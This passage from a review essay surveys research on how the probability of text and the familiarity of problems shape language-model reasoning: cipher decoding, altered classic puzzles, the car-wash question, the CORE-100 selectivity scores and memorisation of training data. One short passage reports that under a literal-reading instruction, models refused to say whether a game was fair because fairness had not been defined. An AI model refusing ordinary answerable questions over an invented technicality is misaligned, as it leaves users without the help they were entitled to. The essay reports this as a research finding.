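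Token counts are useful because they can keep rising after accuracy has reached 100%, but they're ambiguous. A long chain of reasoning might contain more steps, more checking or more digression, and because the text was hidden, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which. An odd-looking result may prompt the model to check its work again. Whatever the reason, o1-preview used more tokens on average when the right answer was unlikely, and still made more mistakes. This fits poorly with the view that a likelihood effect is a sign that models avoid hard reasoning.

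McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the effect could survive training for reasoning, though their data cannot distinguish between them. The model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, and may favour likely tokens at any step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and favour the one that ends in a plausible sentence.

### Written reasoning on single words

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested models that wrote out a chain of thought, a series of steps before the answer, which made their reasoning visible. They used seven-letter words of two tokens each, sorted into five levels by the probability GPT-2 assigned them, from "mariner" and "shrines" down to strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded each word with all 25 possible alphabet shifts and showed the models how to decode one letter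 per line.

GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written steps. With them, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 70% when the answer was made more probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns. The likelihood of the finished word made a large difference even though each letter is a separate problem that the model solves on its own line.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. It generally fell as the shift grew, as expected if each extra step adds a chance of error, but rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. Moving 25 letters back is the same as moving one letter forward, and the models seem to have benefited from the shorter route, which is easier but still a complete and correct way to do the task. A shift of 13 needs the most steps even by the shorter route, so it should have had the lowest accuracy. Instead, accuracy spiked there, presumably because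 rot-13 is so common online.

Prabhakar and colleagues also had GPT-4 shift a sequence of numbers instead of letters, and it was nearly perfect. They conclude that it had the core ability needed for the cipher but failed to apply it consistently. That seems right about the arithmetic, but the number version also removes the need to know each letter's position in the alphabet. Some of the errors with letters may have come from that step, and the success with numbers does not show how many.

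In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) used the same words on a wider range of models while testing a method for writing better prompts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B decoded under 1% of the words, Llama 3.1 405B 44% and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded between 94% and 98%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. At the highest setting, it got about 10 of the 625 words wrong.

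These figures are weak evidence about the effect of likelihood, because Chen and colleagues used only the most probable of the five groups of words. Even that group is an imperfect guide to which words are likely for a modern model. GPT-2's scores put "choosed" in it, which is not standard English, and a model that "corrected" it to "choose" would be marked wrong. The format of the answer can also affect the score more than the decoding does. With a different prompt, o3-mini's score at the highest setting fell from 98% to 25%, and Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results with that prompt to wrongly formatted answers.

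For each shift, they report the improvement from their new prompt but not the accuracy. Among the largest ordinary models, the improvement was greater on the less common shifts. One explanation they offer is that the new prompts spelled out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The greater improvement fits the idea that the models had been worse at rare shifts and so had more to gain. It also suggests that clearer instructions could fix part of this weakness.

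### Guessing the shift of a random string

These studies all infer the prior's influence from mistakes. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) tried to measure a prior more directly by giving models random strings of letters and asking which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced them. A random string hides no message, so nothing in it favours one shift over another, and any consistent preference must come from the model or from how the question is asked.

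For each string, they divided the probability that the model gave to each shift by the probability it gave to one reference shift, then took the logarithm. Their estimate of the prior is close to the average of these logarithms over all the strings, pulled slightly towards equal probabilities. Suppose a model gives a shift of three a probability 20 times that of the reference shift for one string and 5 times for another. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 10, the square root of 20 × 5.

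All three models tested clearly favoured some shifts over others. They were small open models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The Gemma models favoured small shifts. The larger one concentrated its probability on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect Caesar's shift of three. Llama spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

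An uneven preference is not in itself a mistake, and it may have little to do with ciphers. A model that tends to write small numbers whatever the question will appear to prefer small shifts. To connect these preferences with the errors in the earlier studies, an experiment would have to show that the same model misreads real messages in the direction of the shifts it favours. This experiment used no real messages.

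### Near-perfect scores, code and the age of the evidence

As of December 2026, the newest direct rerun of these experiments appears to be the o1-preview study, which tested a model that is now more than two years old. Chen and colleagues published in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are tiny by current standards. There is therefore good evidence that the likelihood effect was large in 2023 and 2024, and that it persisted in the first model trained heavily for reasoning. Its size in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

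The effect is probably much smaller for current models on these particular tasks. o3-mini could already decode 98% of likely words in early 2025, so the original items should be easy for the best current models. With error rates like those in the tank-and-bank example (1% and 0.05%), a test of 100 sentences of each kind would have about a 35% chance of producing no mistakes, and would then show no effect. A new study would need harder items, such as the words beginning with "i", or far more items. GPT-2's scores would also be less suitable, because newer models differ from GPT-2 more than GPT-4 did. GPT-2 was a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4, and errors in its ranking would mostly have obscured the effect rather than created it.

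Many current assistants can also write and run a program. A program that shifts letters treats "owl" and "own" alike, and McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it used one. In 2024 they wrote that code execution seemed necessary to do these tasks well. Within weeks, o1-preview did well on several of them without running code, though not on unlikely sentences in cipher. An assistant that runs code can still miscopy the message into the program or tidy up the result afterwards, and these experiments did not test either step.

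The remaining limitation is that decoding a shuffled sentence is unlike most work that people give to a model. The task allows a clean comparison because it has one right answer, which doesn't depend on plausibility. In an essay or a data analysis, plausibility is often good evidence of correctness, so a model that relies on it will usually be right. Such work resembles the experiments when a correct detail looks wrong, such as an unusual spelling in a quotation or a surprising but genuine value in a table.

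## Tests with altered versions of well-known problems

The surprising detail was in the answer in the cipher experiments, but it can also be in the question, where a model can overlook it and answer a better-known question instead. To test for this, researchers change a fact that decides the answer to a famous puzzle and see whether models still give the original answer.

### Two cars that never meet

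For *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues had 17 people collect simple puzzles from the internet, mostly brain-teasers and children's exercises, and alter them. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same moment and drive towards each other at 60 km/h and 70 km/h. The gap closes by 130 km every hour, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours.

In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other. The distance between them after t hours is now

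300 + 130t

which only grows, so they never meet. Anyone who sets this to zero anyway gets t = −2.3, the old answer with a minus sign. A model that replies "2.3 hours" has done the arithmetic correctly for a question that nobody asked.

The altered puzzle is easier than the original because it needs no arithmetic. But the question is still how many hours the cars will take to meet, which implies that they will, and a careful person might suspect a misprint. The problems are in Chinese, and the Chinese wording makes it clear that the cars move apart. In the English translation they travel "in the opposite directions", which also describes two cars approaching each other. Yan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 failed the English version too, but with that wording 2.3 hours is arguably right.

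### Results from 2025

Among earlier studies, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generated new versions of school word problems for each test, and *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made hard changes to competition problems. According to *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), the first argued that models may be matching their training data, and the second found that memorisation was a major bottleneck. Changing only the numbers is a weak test of substitution, because a model that has memorised a method can apply it to any numbers. Yan and colleagues therefore told their annotators that the original method had to fail on the altered problem.

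Yan and colleagues ended up with 158 pairs of text problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% of the originals and 23% of the altered versions, while o1 solved 86% and 30%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points, partly because they chose originals that leading models could already solve.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 164 competition problems and classic puzzles. One was Fibonacci's problem about a pair of rabbits whose descendants keep breeding. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. This is unusually clear evidence of substitution, because the written reasoning shows the model replacing one condition with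 another.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles and tested eleven models. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variations, the six commercial models scored between 30% (GPT-4o) and 60% (OpenAI's o3).

O'Brien and colleagues took calculations from a set of school word problems and changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 is 1,230. A wrong answer can then show how the model reached it. A model that answers 133 has used ordinary arithmetic, while one that answers 1,203 has probably tried the new rule and made a mistake. The measure is imperfect because ordinary arithmetic also gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. For example, if the digits 1 and 7 are swapped, 11 + 77 becomes 77 + 11, which is still 88.

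When Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, had to infer the rule from only a few examples, it often gave the ordinary answer. With more examples, it did so less often under most rules, and more of its mistakes were failed attempts to apply the new rule. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 84% when it was told the rule, 87% when it saw 512 examples without the rule, and 96% with both. A strong model from 2025 could therefore set aside even ordinary arithmetic most of the time. However, the prompt included a warning that mathematical notation had changed, which altered puzzles lack.

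### More reasoning sometimes made it worse

If models substitute familiar problems to save effort, longer reasoning should reduce the errors. Jang and colleagues tested this with models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered puzzles from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at 66%.

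They also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but fell from 73% to 29% on the original problems.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report the opposite pattern. The reasoning model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. But these are different models, so o3 may have done better for other reasons. Testing one model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner comparison. On the problems of Yan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same without reasoning (27%) as with it (25%).

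These results show that a model can substitute a familiar problem for the one it was given even during long reasoning. In the rabbit problem, the model did more work to reach the wrong answer than the right one required. Ding's phrase about the path of least resistance treats familiar and easy as the same, but here the familiar path was harder. The results do not show whether reasoning generally helps or hurts.

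### Are the altered problems harder?

Some altered puzzles are stranger than the originals, and a model could fail them without recalling anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use one based on the riddle of a dog that crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry, because the river is frozen. In the altered version, the dog crosses on a hot day with heavy rain, and its fur doesn't get wet. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. Altered competition problems carry a similar risk. Jang and colleagues had a language model write 450 variations on competition problems, and only 34 passed their checks.

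The best way to judge difficulty is to give both versions to people. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles and 100 adults. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

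| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so the changes probably didn't make the riddles harder in themselves. In 91% of the models' errors on them, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern would occur if models answered the original riddle in place of the altered one, but not if the altered versions were simply harder.

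The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, but all ran without their reasoning modes and had to explain the answer in a single sentence. The one clear exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took most of the altered riddles literally and averaged 91% across the two versions.

### Do models take the change for a misprint?

A model might treat the two cars driving apart as the user's mistake and correct it. To test this, Yan and colleagues reran their test with an added instruction saying that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. If models had only been correcting misprints, their scores on the altered problems should have risen nearly to the level of the originals. The score of o1 rose from 30% to 41% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 23% to 26%. On average, the gap between scores on the original and altered problems shrank from 52 points to 47.

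The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the *original* problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined fairness.

The misprint explanation is right in some cases. Jang and colleagues gave a model a problem that stated it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In its reasoning, the model called that statement a typing error, and it solved the Tower of Hanoi instead. But when the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions, its score on altered exam problems rose only from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording.

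Most of the errors remained even when the models were told that the questions contained no misprints. Those errors cannot be excused as reasonable guesses that a question one word away from a famous one was misprinted.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

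This question closely resembles an everyday one in which a short distance is a good reason to walk, though it is not an altered version of a particular puzzle. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for the software company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive, so it is easy to get wrong when answered quickly.

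A model can also output "drive" without accounting for the fact that the car has to be there. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. Another model might tend to recommend driving whatever the errand. A test that asks only the original question would mark both models correct.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore also asked about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the right advice is to walk because the car isn't needed. A model that answers "drive" to both questions got the first one right for a reason unrelated to needing the car.

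### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first studied seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive" for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model's answer depended on the need for the car, it should favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

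None of the lines was flat. Each model's preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as its preference for walking to the coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the whole line towards driving by a roughly constant amount in log-odds.

Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 4,400 to 1 (log-odds of 8.4). For a car wash at the same distance, it favoured walking by about 130 to 1 (log-odds of 4.9). The need for the car reduced the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still strongly favoured walking. The shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving was 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

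As in the tank-and-bank example, a stronger prior outweighed the evidence for the right answer. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so on a logarithmic scale it adds or subtracts a fixed amount, much as the need for the car does here. The comparison describes only the models' outputs, and Li and colleagues do not claim to know what happens inside the models.

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away, however the question was phrased. The exception, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its curve had the same shape as the others'. Its preference for walking was weak, about 2.5 to 1 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. When it wrote free answers to a range of questions like the car-wash one, it got only 32% right.

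The experiment with distances measured the models' preference before they had written any reasoning, so it doesn't show how they would answer after working through the problem.

### Scoring both versions

Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to test models whose probabilities are hidden. It contains 100 everyday choices, each in two versions. In the "active" version, an unstated requirement makes one option necessary. For example, moving a couch requires a vehicle. In the "removed" version, a small edit removes the requirement, such as replacing the couch with a lamp. They included a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

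The score is called selectivity:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses the same option when the requirement is removed. A model that always chooses driving has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always chooses walking also has S = 0 − 0 = 0. S is 1 only if the model always chooses driving when the car is needed and walking when it isn't.

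The average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + S)/2. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the demanding option in 91.6% of answers to active versions and 30.6% of answers to removed versions. Its selectivity S was therefore 0.61 and its accuracy over both versions was 80.5%, eleven points below the 91.6% it would score on an ordinary test.

The table shows results for five of the ten models, which Li and colleagues tested in July 2026.

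| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters. It scored 0.009 higher, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in its score, which runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement and would have come first on the active versions alone, but it came fourth of the ten on selectivity.

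### Why the errors ran both ways

All ten models acted on a requirement that had been removed more often than they missed one that still applied. GPT-5.4 acted on the requirement in 31% of its answers to versions where it had been removed, and missed it in 8% of its answers to versions where it applied. If models simply followed the most obvious cue, such as a short distance, they would mostly miss hidden requirements instead.

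Models acted on absent requirements at similar rates in every type of scenario, but they missed real ones mostly in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. There the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 was correct 47% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was always correct.

The experiment with distances suggests that both errors could have the same cause. A model's choice may depend mainly on its usual preference in that kind of situation, while the decisive fact only makes an option more or less likely. If the model usually prefers the careful option, such as taking a vehicle to collect furniture, it would sometimes recommend a vehicle for collecting a lamp. If a strong cue like "50 metres" favours the casual option, it would sometimes recommend leaving the car at home even when it is needed. This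 explanation extends a finding from open models to closed ones, and nobody has tested it directly on the closed models.

Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops on the altered riddles, where it kept finding tricks in questions that had none. In CORE-100 it made only one kind of error. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the demanding option even after the requirement had been removed. Both results are consistent with a model that has become very good at detecting tricks but sometimes detects one by mistake.

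### Prompts and graders that reward a habit

A prompt can seem to improve a model's reasoning when it has only strengthened a habit. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 less selective, because it acted on absent requirements more often. In a fourth prompt, the researchers told models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 was still almost always right when the requirement applied, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

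Other reports of successful prompts need the same check. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a short structured prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 say "drive" in all 100 runs, but that the success rate fell to between 0% and 30% when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. The drop shows how fragile the improvement was. Because driving was always the right answer, the perfect score could come from better reasoning or from a stronger tendency to say "drive".

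Automatic graders can have the same bias. When Li and colleagues told a grading model which requirement a scenario was about, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions with that requirement removed. It made no mistakes on the same responses when given only the question and the correct answer.

Tests that score the familiar and altered versions side by side, like those of Yan and Fascendini and their colleagues, are less exposed to this problem. A model that always looks for a trick does well on real riddles and badly on altered ones, so comparing the two scores reveals the habit. The risk is greatest when every item is a trap. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate, so a model that objected to every request would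 score 100%.

The best of the twelve models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which led CORE-100, avoided only 14.4%. The results differ partly because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a model fail, and partly because models wrote free answers instead of choosing between two options. In a third of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway, so it gave bad advice without having overlooked the decisive fact. The scores show that people can still build questions that defeat strong models, but not how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

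### New mathematics

Yan and colleagues ask whether models are reasoning or reciting solutions they saw in training. By late 2026, recitation could not explain the best models' performance in mathematics. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

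AI systems have also solved problems that had no known solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many results in computer science assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and one of its internal models had found the main algorithm with no human input. A system that could only repeat the most familiar view would have treated the hypothesis as true.

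These results refute the strong claim that models can solve only problems like those in their training data, or that they avoid complex reasoning in general. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim that when a question closely resembles a well-known one, a model may miss the detail that makes it different.

The same model could solve an open problem and fail an altered puzzle, because the tasks differ. An open problem has no stock answer for the model to give, and it is obviously difficult, while the altered puzzle looks easy. A search for a proof can also succeed after many failed attempts. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to Live Science in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer could check the resulting proof. By contrast, a person who asks about a car wash usually gets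 one answer, which nobody checks.

It is unclear how far the narrower version applies to the newest models, because there appears to be no published altered-problem test of GPT-6 Astra or similar models. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (2026) comes closest, with puzzles that people wrote for an online forum, some of them posted after most of the tested models were trained. GPT-6.1 ranked first of nine models, solving 74.8% of a shared set of 255 puzzles. But these puzzles aren't altered versions of famous ones, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had a different puzzle in its training data.

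Newer models seem to answer the car wash question correctly. In an informal poll by Opper, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered that you should drive because the car has to be there. But the question had been famous for months by then, and their training data may well have included the answer. The gift card question would now be a better test.

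## What training data show about likely and memorised text

When a developer publishes a model's training text, researchers can check whether a question or sentence appears in it. Few developers do this, so studies that compare outputs with training data mostly use open models, many of them small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### How often a number or a fact appears

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J-6B and counted how often each number occurs in its public training text, the Pile. After two worked examples, the model got 36% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, though even the rarer numbers occur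 millions of times.

A program that had learned long multiplication would not do better on common numbers than on rare ones. But common numbers may also be easier to multiply, because many are small or round. Razeghi and colleagues did not control for size, and they state that they make no causal claim. McCoy and colleagues later controlled for size in their counting test.

The gap also depended on how well the model could do the task. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With two examples, the model got 76% of these conversions right, with a gap of 39 points between common and rare numbers. With eight examples, it got 99.6% right and the gap disappeared. On the harder conversion of minutes to seconds, going from two examples to sixteen raised accuracy from 26% to 58%, but the gap widened from 63 points to 83 because the model improved first on the common numbers.

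In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a sample the researchers read, a third of the documents answered the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

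People who answered a second set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on those with the fewest documents. This makes it unlikely that questions about obscure subjects were harder because they were badly worded or confusing, though it doesn't rule out every other difference.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model seldom answered those correctly either. The deletions cut the training text by about 30% and made the second model slightly worse in general, which could explain a small part of the drop. The rest of the drop is good evidence that repetition helps a model recall facts. A model can therefore do better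 on familiar subjects because it has learned more about them, without avoiding effort on unfamiliar ones.

### Answers and methods

Models' probabilities may follow the frequency of text in their training data more closely when a task depends on recalling facts. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to phrases in correct answers with how often those phrases occur alongside related phrases from the question in the Pile, the models' training data. The two were clearly correlated for trivia questions, but not significantly for translation or school mathematics. The mathematics result is weak evidence because these models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

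In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method on two models from the company Cohere. They took 5 million training documents and estimated how much each one had raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without each document, which is impractical for millions of documents. They instead used influence functions, which approximate how the model would change if one document counted for slightly more or less in training.

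Ruis and colleagues ranked the training documents by influence for 40 factual questions and 40 questions that needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained steps of the working but were not among the most influential, so the low figures were not just because the sample lacked the answers.

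The influential documents for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, one influential document was JavaScript code that calculates the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers.

The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so the study may have missed more influential ones. The researchers also chose easy questions, of types that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a model can depend heavily on its training data without having seen the answer it gives. This may also help explain substitution, since a model could apply a learned method to an altered problem that the method no longer solves.

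### Adding passages to the training text

In verbatim memorisation, a model reproduces a long passage of its training data word for word. This is hard to study in finished models because both simplicity and repetition can make a passage easy to memorise. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, separated these causes by adding passages to the training text.

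Researchers made two copies of a Pythia model saved partway through pretraining. The control copy continued training on the original data. The treated copy continued on the same data, except that new passages replaced some of the text at regular intervals, for example once in every 50,000 training examples. These passages came from web pages more recent than the Pile, the original training data, so the model had not seen them before. If the treated copy could reproduce a passage and the control copy could not, the added exposures had to be the reason.

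To measure memorisation, Huang and colleagues gave the model part of a passage, had it continue the text by greedy decoding, and counted how many tokens in a row were correct. After one exposure to a passage, the largest model they tested reproduced at most about 12 tokens, even though the setup favoured memorisation. Each training step used 128 examples instead of the 1,024 in Pythia's original pretraining, so a single passage had more effect. The model memorised longer stretches only after repeated exposures.

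They also shuffled the tokens of each passage, which kept the vocabulary the same but made the text much less predictable. With equal exposure, the models usually memorised longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. The finding that models memorise lower-perplexity text more readily is based on this comparison.

One likely reason is that a model has less to store when text is predictable. The average information per token, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Suppose a 50-token passage has a perplexity of 8 before the model trains on it. The model then lacks 50 × 3 = 150 bits of information about the passage. If shuffling the passage raises its perplexity to 1,024, the model lacks 50 × 10 = 500 bits.

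However, shuffled text is an extreme comparison, so it reveals little about whether a model memorises one ordinary passage more easily than another. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on this in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data containing inserted passages, each repeated a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256. The smaller models memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger ones memorised those from popular books only slightly better. Repetition mattered far more than popularity, and the same number of repetitions had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

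These findings concern what a model stores, though Ding cites the work of Huang and colleagues as evidence of what models prefer to write. Huang and colleagues gave the model part of a passage and tested whether it could supply the rest. They did not offer it a choice between likely and unlikely text, or between an easy method and a hard one. A model may not prefer to write the kind of text it memorises most easily.

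### A sentence the model had not yet seen

A fully trained Pythia model could reproduce some passages that seemed to be rare in the Pile, which appeared to contradict the finding about repetition. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example from a list of medical abbreviations. When the prompt ended with "SGOT", the model wrote out the full name, "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", and then continued to the next entry, ALT, in the same format. This output occurs only once in the Pile.

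The researchers then tested a version of the model saved before training had reached that text, and it produced the same words. It had evidently learned the abbreviations and the format of such lists from other documents.

Huang and colleagues sorted the apparent exceptions into four types. Of these exceptions, 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that vary. Another 21% were slight variants of other text, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered sequence, and 8% combined common phrases.

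Models also use prediction to fill in parts of passages they have memorised. The first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* ends with "thank you very much". When researchers disrupted a model's internal representation of the sentence's opening words, it often failed to produce "thank". But "much" did not depend on the opening in this way, because it is easy to guess after "thank you very".

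Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training text, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

They then repeated the process, but also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence. The figure fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining cases were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So most of the 40% probably came from partial or near copies that the first deletion had missed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment in which many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other standard wording, which often exists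 in slightly different versions.

### How much likely text is copied

These results help interpret the finding by Wuhrmann and colleagues that only 41% of Pythia's highly probable six-token runs had an exact match in the Pile. Some of the other 59% may differ from the training text by only a word or a comma. But an exact match does not prove copying, since many of the matches were stock phrases. In the outputs about drugs, half of all the runs occurred more than 50 times in the Pile.

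Wuhrmann and colleagues also varied the temperature for the prompts about genetics. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 made the output more predictable and, as expected, increased the number of highly probable runs from 1,337 to 8,787, but the share of those runs that exactly matched the training text stayed at about a third.

Likelihood and copying are still related. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 50-character snippets with a match in a large collection of web text had lower perplexity on average than snippets without one.

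To separate copying from prediction, researchers need to know how often a model would produce text that matches a passage it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from articles in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended.

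| Length of continuation | Reproduced exactly, articles in the training data | Baseline from later articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Prediction alone could therefore explain about a quarter of the exact 10-token matches but almost none of the 50-token ones. The single match behind the 0.04% turned out to come from text that was in the training data after all. Wuhrmann and colleagues traced runs of only six tokens, so an exact match there is weak evidence of copying.

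Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. For *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data, they used a newer book by the same author as the baseline. After they removed the newer book's quotations from older works, its most probable 50-token passage had a probability of about 10^−21, given the 50 tokens before it. Passages above this level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of the book.

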